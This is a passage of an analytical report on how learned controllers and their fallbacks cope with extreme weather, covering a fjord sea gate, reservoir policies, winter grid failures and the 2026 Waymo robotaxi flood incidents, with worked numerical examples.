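They tested the method on three three-day periods from 2018, one with normal tides and two in which the sea stayed unusually low or high for more than 24 hours. For each period they trained three policies, each on 6,000 simulated runs, and kept the best. The baseline followed the Danish Coastal Authority's internal guidelines and used no forecast.

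| Sea level | Controller | Time in safe range | Lowest fjord level | Highest fjord level | Gate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Baseline | 63% | −0.1 cm | 7.3 cm | 26 |
| Normal | Learned | 100% | 4.0 cm | 7.6 cm | 40 |
| Low | Baseline | 82% | −0.2 cm | 14.7 cm | 36 |
| Low | Learned | 100% | 3.5 cm | 14.7 cm | 37 |
| High | Baseline | 77% | 5.5 cm | 27.0 cm | 26 |
| High | Learned | 100% | 6.0 cm | 17.2 cm | 32 |

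With normal tides, the baseline was outside the safe range more than a third of the time, but never by more than about a millimetre. It kept draining the fjord until the level reached zero, so a rule to stop at 2 cm would probably have prevented most of these violations. The high-water case is better evidence that learning helps. The baseline let the fjord rise 2 cm above the limit, while the learned policy kept it almost 8 cm below, presumably by draining water before the sea rose.

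The study tested no policy on weather outside its training range. Each policy was tested on the same three-day period it had trained on. During training, the simulation varied the sea level by up to half a centimetre and the wind by up to half a metre per second, while the test used the measured values unchanged. Errors in a real storm-surge forecast would probably be much larger than these variations. Kristjansen and colleagues trained 50 policies for each combination of period and safety weight, using six weights, and again tested each policy on the weather it had trained on. Even the worst policy let the water level leave the permitted range only about 0.55% of the time, so the good results were not just due to a lucky training run.

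The tests also did not include retraining, and a single policy controlled each three-day period from start to finish. In operation, a new forecast would arrive every six hours and training would take about another hour, during which the old policy would keep running. A policy could therefore be using a forecast up to seven hours old. To test this, researchers could replay a past storm with the forecasts that meteorologists issued at the time, and replace the policy whenever a new one would have been ready. The early forecasts would contain realistic errors, so the test would show how well the updated policies correct the effects of earlier decisions based on them.

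The simulation uses monthly average flows for the streams, so it leaves out floods from the land even if the sea forecast is perfect. The average January inflow raises the fjord by about 2.6 cm in a day when the gates are shut. An inflow four times as large would add another 7.7 cm, using up nearly all the room the learned policy left in the high-water test. Heavy rain and a high sea can come in the same storm, but training on average flows doesn't teach a policy to leave extra room for the added inflow.

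Assuming a flat water surface is also a problem in storms, because strong wind can push the water to one end of the fjord and make readings differ by 70 cm, almost three times the width of the safe range. Kristjansen and colleagues plan to model this slope and the streams better, and add a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

Their group's earlier work on a detention pond near Aarhus did include a shield, but it covered only small departures from five recorded showers. By Goorden and colleagues' figures, the heaviest averaged about 2 mm of rain an hour. They named relearning with updated forecasts as a next step, and the sea-gate method does this.

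Relearning suits systems that change slowly. The fjord takes days to change much, so there is time for an hour of training. An urban basin that fills within an hour would flood before the new policy was ready, so its designers would have to train much faster or prepare a policy in advance.

### Reservoir policies and short inflow records

Reservoir engineers have long used a related method called policy search. The engineer writes a release rule with adjustable numbers, such as how full the reservoir may be in each month. A computer simulates the rule over the recorded inflows and adjusts the numbers until the rule's performance stops improving. With enough numbers to adjust, the rule fits the particular floods and droughts in the record. If the only great flood in forty years came in mid-February, the search may produce a rule that empties the reservoir just before mid-February and keeps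 it full in March. That rule will score well on the record, although the next great flood could easily come in March.

In 2020, Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider applied two machine learning remedies to this problem, bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation. The invented 40-unit basin can show what each can do about a record storm. Its largest recorded storm was 25 units, so the lowest-cost policy keeps 15 units of water in the basin. Suppose the next largest storms were 22 and 21 units.

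Bootstrap aggregation creates many artificial records by drawing forty years at random from the original forty, with repetition allowed. The engineer finds the best policy for each artificial record and averages their decisions. The chance that an artificial record leaves out the largest storm is

(1 − 1/40)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36

In those cases the best policy keeps at least 18. Averaged over all the artificial records, the policies keep about 16, slightly more than before. The basin would now overflow by 1 even in the largest storm on record. Averaging stops a policy from depending too much on one event, but here that event was the only evidence of large storms. No artificial record contains a storm above 25. An engineer who draws weeks instead of years can get longer wet spells than any on record, but no single week will be wetter than the wettest on record.

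Cross-validation holds back some years for testing. The engineer divides the forty years into five groups of eight, with the two largest storms in different groups, then finds the best policy from four groups and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group. When the storm of 25 is in the test group, the largest training storm is 22, so the policy keeps 18 and the storm causes an overflow of 3. Keeping 15 seemed to give an average gain of 15 a year on the full record, but the policies chosen in cross-validation gain an average of only 8.1 a year in the held-out years.

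The engineer can use the same procedure to choose a safety margin, by keeping fewer units than the largest training storm would allow:

| Safety margin (units) | Average yearly cost in held-out years |
|---|---|
| 0 | −8.1 |
| 1 | −9.6 |
| 2 | −11.1 |
| 3 | −12.6 |
| 4 | −11.6 |

A margin of 3 is best, so the final policy keeps 12 units instead of 15. A storm of 27.5, which is 10% larger than the record, would now fit in the basin instead of overflowing by 2.5. However, the margin of 3 is the gap between the two largest recorded storms. If the second largest had been 24, cross-validation would have chosen a margin of 1. The method prepares the policy for a new record that exceeds the old one by about as much as the old one exceeded the second-largest storm, so a storm of 35 would still overflow by 7.

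### Reservoirs in a different climate

Both remedies only rearrange past records, so neither adds information about warming. To test a reservoir policy in a future climate, engineers can put projected rain and temperature through a hydrological model and run the policy on the resulting inflows. They should also train a second policy on those inflows for comparison. If both policies fail, the reservoir is probably too small for the new climate, but if only the original fails, retraining may be enough.

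Splitting climate projections by year has a similar problem to splitting data at random. If an engineer trains a policy on inflows from five climate models and tests it on different years from the same five, the test years will share the models' errors and their assumptions about emissions. Holding out a whole climate model, or the scenario with the most warming, would better test how the policy performs when the projections are wrong. Feng and colleagues tested their seawall policies in a similar way, by simulating planners who had been misinformed about the climate.

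Recent work on learned reservoir control has focused on other difficulties. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated dam as one of six practical problems for reinforcement learning. The policy sets each day's water release from the current level, an average of past demand and the time of year. It has no inflow measurement or forecast, so it can detect a flood only when the level rises. In 13 year-long test episodes, a standard learning algorithm scored higher than four simple rules and was much better at avoiding overflows.

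Those rules were weak baselines. One chose releases at random, two always released the same amount, and the other followed past demand. None used the water level, so none could respond to a reservoir that was about to overflow. The data include past decisions by human experts, which would make a more informative baseline. Salaorni and colleagues list changing conditions over time as a feature of their currency-trading problem but not of the dam problem, so the benchmark is not designed to measure what happens when the climate shifts.

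*MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) trains a separate controller for each reservoir in a network and uses a language model to interpret weather forecasts, regulations and news. In experiments based on US Geological Survey data, it reports 23% better handling of uncertainty and a 68% faster response to floods. A faster response is useful but does not necessarily mean less flooding. Its safety measure is based only on how often a reservoir is above its safe level, so a slight excess counts the same as a disastrous one.

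Fu and colleagues' calculation of how errors build up along a river also assumes that each reservoir's error is independent, which would not hold in a large storm. If each reservoir adds an independent error of 7%, ten reservoirs give 7% × √10, or about 22%. When one storm covers the whole basin, the errors are likely to go in the same direction, and if they were perfectly correlated they would add up to 70%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that correlation makes the errors grow faster, and their controllers coordinate more closely when neighbouring reservoirs have similar weather. Testing the network on a storm that hits every reservoir at once, and is larger than any in the training data, would show whether this coordination is enough.

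Operators have used forecasts to manage real reservoirs such as Lake Mendocino, but the release method described for Lake Mendocino is an explicit rule rather than a learned policy. Its field record therefore provides little evidence of how a learned policy would behave in an unfamiliar flood.

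## Power grids, where a storm also breaks the system

On a power grid, actions that worked in training may stop working in extreme weather, whereas opening a basin's gate still lets water out even when a record storm has filled the basin higher than any storm in the training record did. Extreme cold raises the demand for heating while it freezes instruments in power stations, ices wind turbines and interrupts the gas supply. Extreme heat raises the demand for cooling, and hot power lines sag and can carry less. A learned controller then has to handle demand outside its training range on a grid that has lost some of its parts. Switching that relieved an overloaded line on the intact grid may overload another when several lines are down.

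*Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how energy systems cope with such events. It points out that systems that share spare capacity need less of it, but this saving shrinks or disappears when one event disrupts them all.

### Ten generators and one cold spell

Imagine a grid with ten generators of 100 megawatts (MW) each, and suppose each is out of service on 5% of winter days. If the outages are independent, the chance that exactly k generators are out is

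P(k) = C(10, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k generators from ten. Five or more are out on about 0.006% of days, or one winter day in 16,000.

If cold causes most of the outages, each generator might have a 32% chance of being out on the one winter day in ten that is very cold, and a 2% chance on other days. Its average chance of being out is still 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5%. In the most extreme case, a single cold spell stops all ten generators at once.

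| Generators out | Independent outages | Outages mostly caused by cold | All ten fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% of days | 73.7% | 95% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 6.8% | 5% |
| Five or more | 0.006% | 1.9% | 5% |

Each generator is out one day in twenty on all of these grids, so an engineer who examined the generators one at a time could not tell the grids apart. The grids with correlated outages even have more days on which every generator works.

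Higher demand in cold weather makes the difference larger. Suppose demand is 700 MW on ordinary days and 850 MW on very cold ones, so the grid can lose three generators on an ordinary day and still meet demand, but only one on a very cold day. If outages are independent, supply falls short on about 1% of winter days. If cold causes the outages, supply falls short on about 9% of winter days, nearly all of them very cold.

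These shortages are far more frequent than those on a real grid, but the outage rate on cold days is plausible. Goggin (2026), a consultant who testified to Congress, put the outage rate of gas plants in one central US region at 25% during the January 2026 winter storm.

If a designer simulates generator outages as independent events, the controller will train on almost none of the situations that matter. A thousand simulated winter days would probably include no day with five generators out, but would include about 19 such days if the outages were driven by cold.

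### Forecasting, storage and switching

Demand forecasting is the most established use of machine learning on grids, and some utilities have used neural networks for it since the 1990s. Operators use the forecasts to decide, sometimes days ahead, which plants to start.

Software has more direct control over batteries. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, uses machine learning and other methods to bid batteries into electricity markets and decide when they charge and discharge. Switching means changing how lines connect at a substation, which moves power away from an overloaded line without starting another plant. Learned switching policies have mostly run in simulation or proposed actions to a human operator.

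A battery policy has to give up ordinary trading profits to keep the batteries full for a rare emergency, which is the reverse of the reservoir's problem. In Texas, batteries supplied 3,800 MW at peak times in January 2025, according to Utility Dive. Assuming they could sustain that output for four hours, they held 15,200 megawatt-hours. In February 2021, Texas was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation for 54 hours, and the same batteries would have held enough energy to cover about 27 minutes of that shortfall. A better policy can improve when that energy is used, but it cannot make up for a shortfall that lasts two days.

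### The storms of 2021 and 2022

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, jointly investigate major US winter failures. Their *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) compares the demand forecasts for 15 February with estimated demand had there been no blackouts. It covers three operators: ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid; the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), to its north; and the southern part of MISO, which runs a grid down the middle of the country.

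| Days ahead | ERCOT | MISO South | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | −9.0% | −17.9% | about −4% |
| Four | −4.6% | −15.2% | −2.8% |
| Three | −4.1% | −12.5% | −2.6% |
| One | −0.05% | −1.2% | +3.0% |

(A minus sign means that the forecast was too low.)

Five days ahead, ERCOT's forecast of peak demand was off by about 6,900 MW. An error that early matters because some plants need more than a day to start, and because gas traders do most of their business before a weekend, in this case a long holiday weekend. By the day before, the error was only about 40 MW, which is remarkably good given that the estimated peak of 76,819 MW was 10% above the winter record Texas had set the previous evening. But nobody could measure the demand of customers without power, so the 40 MW figure is partly a comparison between two estimates.

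The inquiry did not report whether the models behind these forecasts were learned. ERCOT used weather data from two suppliers and, that week, switched from using one forecast model for the whole day to using different models for different hours. At SPP, a team that assesses uncertainty warned operators that the forecasts might be too low. Some of the accuracy may therefore have come from people who recognised that the week was unusual. These results should not be counted for or against machine learning.

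The Texas blackouts had a different cause, the loss of generation. Across the three regions, 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failures to start. Freezing caused 44% of them and fuel problems 31%, mostly a shortage of natural gas. Another 21% had mechanical or electrical causes, which also became more common as temperatures fell. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died during the event. A perfect demand forecast would have changed little, because it would not have predicted which plants would freeze.

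In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott disabled even more generation in the eastern half of the country. Unplanned outages reached 90,500 MW, or 13% of the generation expected to be available on the US part of the eastern grid (FERC, 2023). They had reached 61,300 MW in February 2021 and 29,700 MW during a cold spell in 2011. PJM, the largest US grid operator, also underestimated demand as the cold arrived on the Friday before Christmas. A forecast model would have had few earlier examples of such cold at the start of a holiday.

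Elliott also showed the limits of relying on neighbouring grids. Two Kentucky utilities ordered blackouts for the first time in their history. According to an order by the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023), they had lost some of their own plants, and then lost imports and a shared reserve because those grids were short of power for the same reason. A controller that treats imports as an independent backup would make the ten-generator mistake on a larger scale.

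### Forecasts that were too high

More recent winters have gone better. Outages peaked at 71,022 MW in January 2025, more than in February 2021, but FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* found that no operator had to cut off customers. Total outages alone are a poor measure of danger, because a large grid with working connections can withstand larger losses than an isolated one. Texas can import only slightly more than 1,000 MW, while MISO drew nearly 13,000 MW in 2021 from the east, where the weather was milder.

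Winter Storms Fern and Gianna in early 2026 are the latest comparable events with an official review. The review, which FERC announced in September, found outages about as large as those in January 2025 and no significant disruption. It credited better preparation, new cold-weather standards and emergency orders that made more generation available. Even so, NERC's chief executive said the storms had brought the system "close to the edge". Power Magazine counted 26 energy emergency alerts during Fern, two at the highest level.

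This time, during Winter Storm Fern, the demand forecasts were too high. ERCOT's *Post-Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) records demand below the forecast, and RTO Insider's *PJM* (2026) reports that PJM told its members of relatively large errors in the same direction. PJM attributed its errors to higher temperatures than expected and to school and office closures, according to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026).

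In Texas, large customers lowered the peak considerably by using less power. ERCOT (2026) estimated that oil and gas operations used about 4,200 MW less than normal and cryptocurrency miners about 4,100 MW less. Smaller cuts by steelworks, data centres and hydrogen plants brought the total to 8,965 MW. Adding this back gives a Monday morning peak of 84,558 MW, which implies that the actual peak was about 75,600 MW.

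A model trained on earlier cold spells would have had little chance to learn this. The temperature could be well within its training range even though customers were behaving in a new way. Adding a fixed margin to correct the 2021 errors would have made the 2026 forecasts worse. Forecasting too much demand is safer than forecasting too little, because the usual result is wasted money rather than deaths, but it can also lead operators to use up scarce fuel before they need it.

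FERC's announcement lists demand forecasting as still needing improvement, but again does not specify whether the current tools are learned. Forecasting demand is likely to get harder. Robb (2026), in *Testimony of James B. Robb*, told Congress that demand is growing faster than supply. Demand records may therefore go out of date faster than weather records.

### The grid competitions

The best-known tests of learned grid controllers are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Entrants train a controller in Grid2Op, an open simulator that advances in five-minute steps. At each step the controller receives the power flows and may switch lines, rearrange connections at a substation or change the output of generators. The simulator then recalculates the flows and disconnects lines that stay overloaded, so one bad decision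 can cascade into a simulated blackout. This closed-loop test is demanding because even a medium-sized grid has tens of thousands of possible switching actions.

The 2020 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two tracks. In the robustness track, an adversary disconnected one of ten important lines about once a day and kept it out for four hours. The adaptability track varied the share of renewable energy. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both. Its method narrowed the possible actions to a smaller set, trained a policy to rank them, and simulated the leading candidates before acting. The team scored much lower in the adaptability track, but that grid was also about three times as large, so the difference can't be attributed to the changed energy mix alone.

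Dorfer and colleagues won a 2022 round with the method they describe in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*. The method searches ahead through possible sequences of switching actions, as a chess program does with moves. In their experiments, switching led to an average 60% reduction in how much operators had to change generators' output.

These results show that learned switching can save money and cope with the loss of a line, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a winter storm. The adversary attacked one line at a time from a short list, and the line came back after four hours. In the 2021 storm, hundreds of generators failed over several days from a common cause, and many could not return until the weather warmed or the gas supply recovered. A policy that had learned to wait out a four-hour attack could make serious mistakes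 in such a storm.

Later work has made the tests more realistic in other ways. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), developed with help from grid operators, provides a set of standard tasks on RTE's simulator and includes the operators' rules of thumb and safety constraints. That gives researchers stronger baselines, but the benchmark doesn't reconstruct an extreme storm. A 2026 review by Ruan and colleagues still lists realistic simulation, the use of machine learning and the shortage of data on extreme events among the field's open challenges.

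### Letting the weather choose the outages

To train or test a controller for a storm like the one in 2021, an engineer would first simulate the weather across the region and calculate the resulting demand. The engineer would then estimate each plant's chance of failing in that weather using a fragility curve, which relates the severity of the weather to the probability of failure. After randomly selecting which plants fail according to these probabilities, the engineer would run the controller on the damaged grid and repeat the calculation hour by hour, since the controller's actions affect which lines become overloaded next.

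A realistic scenario generator has to model the gas network as well as temperature and the electric grid, because plants that burn gas from the same frozen wells fail together even if their own equipment is sound. It also has to include the effect of power cuts on the gas supply. US gas production outside Alaska and Hawaii fell by 28% between 8 and 17 February 2021.

The fragility curves are the weakest part. A plant's stated limits don't reliably predict when it will fail, since 81% of the freeze-related outages in 2021 happened at temperatures above the unit's design temperature. FERC reported that in the 2022 storm, nearly 80% of the units that failed did so above their documented minimum operating temperature. An engineer can fit the curves to actual outages instead, but only a handful of storms provide the data. Owners have also since been protecting their plants against cold, so curves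 fitted to 2021 would probably overestimate the outages of 2026, though nobody can say by how much until the next comparable cold spell.

Experts can disagree about what failed. Ruan and colleagues, citing the Texas utility regulator, call the loss of wind power a trigger and a primary cause of the 2021 blackout. The federal inquiry puts more weight on the gas supply and on unprepared generators of all kinds. Of the units that failed, 58% burned gas and 27% were wind farms. The inquiry is the better basis for a scenario generator because it classified the outages unit by unit. A controller trained on the other account would learn to rely on the wind forecast to anticipate shortages and to treat gas plants as reliable.

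Even heavy-tailed distributions fitted to past blackouts can underestimate larger ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted two such distributions to the smaller 75% of US outages from 2000 to 2023, and both greatly underestimated the largest 25%. One explanation is that large blackouts arise differently from small ones, through failures that cause further failures. If so, a designer has to simulate how failures spread rather than extrapolate from smaller blackouts.

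### The loss of any one part

Grid engineers already use a standard test that does not depend on estimated probabilities. The N−1 criterion requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one line, generator or other major element. Suppose three parallel lines can carry 100 MW each and together carry 180 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and the grid passes. If a second fails, the last line would have to carry all 180 MW and would disconnect too. Operators therefore adjust the grid after the first loss so that it could survive another.

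A regulator could test a learned policy by simulating its response to each single outage in turn, using the test like a design storm. The test would catch a policy that saves money by running the grid too close to its limits.

But a grid can meet this criterion and still run short of power in extreme cold. On a very cold day, the imaginary grid of ten generators has 1,000 MW of capacity and 850 MW of demand, so it passes because it can lose any one generator and still meet demand. It runs short on 88% of such days, however, because two or more generators are usually out. The criterion works well when failures are rare and independent, because operators can then usually deal with one failure before another occurs.

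Requiring the grid to survive every combination of failures isn't feasible. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single outages, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Far more than three elements failed in 2021. A weather scenario helps by narrowing these combinations to the few that a single storm could plausibly cause.

NERC's standards include something closer to a design storm, the Extreme Cold Weather Temperature. For each generator, this is the temperature that its site has fallen below in only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) reports that 99% of winter generating capacity can operate at this temperature. That is reassuring about ordinary cold, but the threshold is mild by the standards of dam or drainage design. Winter has about 2,160 hours, so the temperature falls below the threshold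 for an average of about four hours a year. These hours cluster, and a severe cold spell may contain many years' worth. Owners also rate their own generators, and their ratings proved too optimistic in both 2021 and 2022.

NERC has added a planning standard, TPL-008-1, that requires planners to study the grid under a benchmark heat event and a benchmark cold event, chosen from at least 40 years of temperature data. Unlike N−1, this tests demand and equipment under the same weather. Because the climate is warming, a heat benchmark taken from the past will probably be too mild. The direction of the error is less clear for cold. Record cold has become rarer, but the 2021 inquiry cites research linking changes in the Arctic to severe winter weather in the United States.

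### When operators cut the power

If supply cannot meet demand, operators disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest. This is called load shedding, and it is the fallback of last resort. The resulting safe state is a smaller grid in which supply matches demand but some people are without power.

The trigger for cutting power is a single measurement, the grid's frequency. American grids run at 60 cycles a second, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, whatever caused the shortage. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021, ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts, but generators kept failing and the frequency kept falling. If it had stayed too low for nine minutes, protective relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW more generation, which might have blacked out the whole grid. Operators raised it again after more than four minutes. At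 the worst point that day, they had cut 20,000 MW of demand.

That night is the best evidence for keeping a fallback that does not depend on recognising the storm. Ruan and colleagues argue that rule-based emergency plans are no longer enough for extreme events and that operators need to adapt to the worst cases. They are probably right about preparation, since a plan based on past winters left Texas short of working power plants. But in the last minutes, an old rule about frequency still applied, even though no one had trained for the condition the grid was in.

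Some of the power cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which reduced generation. A learned policy could in principle choose the cuts better, but only if its model of the grid included those facilities. Operators did not know which customers were critical to the gas supply, and software using the same customer list would not have identified them either.

Reliability bodies have so far kept people in charge. NERC's standards require certified operators in the control room, and its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats such tools as support for operators' decisions. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot and colleagues, 2022) likewise expects operators to remain in control for the foreseeable future. Its version of the competition required each controller to raise an alarm, ahead of time, when it had little confidence in its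 own actions. Alarms drew on a limited budget representing the operator's attention, so a controller that raised them constantly would have no budget left when it needed help.

Keeping a person in charge protects less against a bad forecast than against a bad switching action. An operator can refuse a strange action, but has few ways to notice that predicted demand for next Monday is 9% too low. SPP's practice of having a separate team question the forecast seems a better safeguard there, and it would work equally well with a learned forecast. By November 2026 most generators had prepared for extreme cold, according to *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026), but NERC's chief executive warned that the grid still faced serious reliability risks in winter.

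## Does the fallback act in time, and is it safe?

Texas operators could save their grid in 2021 because one measurement, the frequency, showed the danger and they had a clear action to take. A driverless taxi on a flooding street has neither. The water ahead may be a few centimetres deep or a metre, and stopping, the usual fallback for a car, can leave it in rising water. Floods caught robotaxis several times in 2026, and these incidents are a rough test of the fallback outside simulation.

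A handover to a fallback has four parts. The system detects a dangerous condition, decides on a response and carries it out, which should bring it to a safe state. The first three parts all take time. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 miles an hour, or 17.9 metres per second, and needs one second to recognise deep water and decide to stop. It covers 18 metres in that second. If it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, gently enough for a wet road, it needs another

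17.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 53 metres

So the car has to recognise the water from at least 71 metres away, while it is still in its recoverable region. The handover takes about seven seconds, and the stopped car then has to remain safe until the storm ends or somebody moves it.

### San Antonio: the car detected the water

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began operating in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. On 20 April, one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San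 Antonio* that the flood swept the car into a creek. They add that another empty Waymo car had been stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

Detection worked on 20 April, but the decision was wrong. The filing gives the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow down without stopping for a lane that may be impassable. Slowing down is a sensible response to a wet road, but it gives little protection in deep water. A car of 2,000 kg with an underside of 8 square metres displaces its own weight once the water is

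2,000 / (1,000 × 8) = 0.25 metres

above its underside. With 20 cm of ground clearance, it would float in about 45 cm of water if none leaked in. A current can push it sideways before then, because the tyres press less firmly on the road. A lower speed changes none of this, so a compromise between driving on and stopping was more dangerous than stopping.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all estimated to have the defect. This means their software could respond in this way, not that they had driven into floods.

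As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, which in effect narrowed the operational design domain. The filing describes no change to how a car responds after it detects water. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to the company, required an amended report describing it.

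### Atlanta: the flood came before the trigger

The interim limits had been in force for a month when a storm hit Atlanta on 20 May and another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street. The company said the water rose before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. It also rose before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

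Here the fleet's trigger failed at the detection stage. Waymo told the city's main newspaper that official alerts were only one of the inputs it used, and that the storm had been unpredicted and rapid (AJC, 2026). That is a fair defence of the people watching the weather, since a cloudburst over one city is among the hardest events to forecast. But it also means limits based on forecasts and alerts cannot protect a car from every flood. A weather trigger would also miss flooding from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to that.

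Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta had to be recovered and that the storm delayed "a handful" of others. Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, was riding in a Waymo that day, and her account shows what a delay could involve. Her 20-minute journey took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes, and then got out by itself. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge, and an agent had to reverse it again.

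In the car park, the fallback itself put the car in the water. The other two stops could have been failures to detect the water or to respond to it, and a passenger cannot tell which.

By the next day, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio had been without service since late April (TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Waymo had told the regulator that it did not yet have a final remedy, and its interim measures were meant to keep cars away from a known risk of flooding. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* is therefore slightly unfair to say in its subtitle that the software patch had not worked. But Waymo had kept carrying passengers without a final remedy, relying on a trigger that could miss a sudden storm and on cars that might not respond properly if it did.

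### San Francisco: a storm the company was tracking

Waymo had more warning on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. It had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of its cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports.

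At about 10:20 a.m., one of the remaining cars stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the only passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Around the same time, a passenger in another Waymo posted that the trip across the city had already taken an hour and a half and that the car had pulled over at least ten times. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, also reports that several of the cars caused traffic jams.

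Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street. The passenger's journey must have begun before nine, and ten stops would have taken a while, so at least one car was probably having trouble long before the suspension. Reducing the fleet left fewer cars to get stuck, but it did not help a car already at a flooded street.

Unlike the San Antonio car, the car on Oak Street detected a hazard and stopped. But the decision to suspend service that day came too late, and the safe state obstructed everyone else.

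### Was the rain a record?

The storm broke downtown San Francisco's rainfall record for 18 November by one millimetre. According to National Weather Service figures in Inland News Today's *‘Rain Bomb’ swamps South Florida; Record rain in San Francisco* (2026), 2.28 inches (57.9 mm) fell between midnight and Wednesday afternoon, compared with 2.24 inches (56.9 mm) on the same date in 1918. Barmann (2026), in *Day Around the Bay*, described the record more broadly, as a one-day rainfall record that had stood for 108 years.

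Such records are common. By the 1/n rule, a station with 100 years of measurements has a 1% chance of setting a new record on any given date, even in a stationary climate. That averages between three and four records a year.

The hourly rainfall was more unusual. *Heavy rains swamp Bay Area and Florida East Coast* (Gerard, 2026) reports that San Francisco's airport, south of the city, had its wettest November day on record. Citing fellow meteorologist Daniel Swain, Gerard adds that the airport also had its wettest hour, with 0.73 inches (18.5 mm), and that engineers had not built the drains for such rates. The airport's figure doesn't show how hard it rained on Oak Street. But the relevant measure for a car or an urban drainage basin is rain over an hour or less, and a trigger that compared only daily totals with past storms could have treated the day as barely exceptional while the streets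 were flooding.

### Why stopping may not be safe

Stopping is a safe fallback on most roads because the danger comes from the car's own movement, but floodwater may rise around a stopped car. Engineers usually build streets higher in the middle so that rain runs to the sides, and the kerb, where a car normally pulls over, is therefore often the first part to flood. A car that stops in ten centimetres of water may be in forty centimetres half an hour later, with a passenger who must choose between staying inside and wading out.

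The stopped car can also endanger others. If it stops in the only passable lane of a flooded street, it holds up everyone behind it, possibly in rising water, and may delay an ambulance.

Stopping can also be unnecessary. In early May, a Waymo stalled at water on a road in Austin, and witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today. If Waymo made its cars stop more readily, it would probably prevent some accidents like the one in San Antonio and cause more obstructions like the one in Austin. To reduce both, Waymo would have to make its cars better at judging water depth.

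Human drivers are an imperfect standard. A driver who gets through a flooded street may just have been lucky. At about 10:35 on the morning of the San Francisco flood, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars at another junction. But human drivers have an advantage once they have stopped, because they can usually turn round, follow a police officer's directions or mount a pavement without asking anyone.

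A better safe state for a robotaxi might be the last high, dry place on its route where it would not block traffic. The car could choose such places from a map of street elevations and known flood zones, and turn back while the way was still open. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, expected many of the same areas to flood again during the winter, so the map would remain useful. But turning back takes longer than stopping, so the car has to detect the problem earlier.

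### One storm, one fleet

Robotaxis in one city run similar software and drive in the same weather, so, like the ten generators in a cold spell, they are likely to need help at the same time. There may then be too few people to help them all.

A hypothetical fleet of 300 cars has ten remote agents, each of whom needs ten minutes to free a car, so together they can free 60 cars an hour. In an ordinary hour, 1% of the cars need help, so three calls arrive and most of the agents are idle. If 40% of the fleet stops within a few minutes during a storm, 120 calls arrive almost together and the last passenger waits two hours. Halving the fleet before the storm reduces that wait to one hour, but a shallow flood can still become deep in that time.

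The passenger whose car had pulled over ten times in San Francisco could no longer reach support and guessed that too many people were calling, though Waymo may have had other difficulties. In Atlanta, Knudsen's app at first estimated 54 minutes for roadside help, but a car with a human driver picked her up in about 20. Public services are also busiest at such times. San Francisco received a record number of emergency calls on the day of the storm (Maripuu, 2026, *San Francisco deluged by heavy rain, flooding as city fields record number*).

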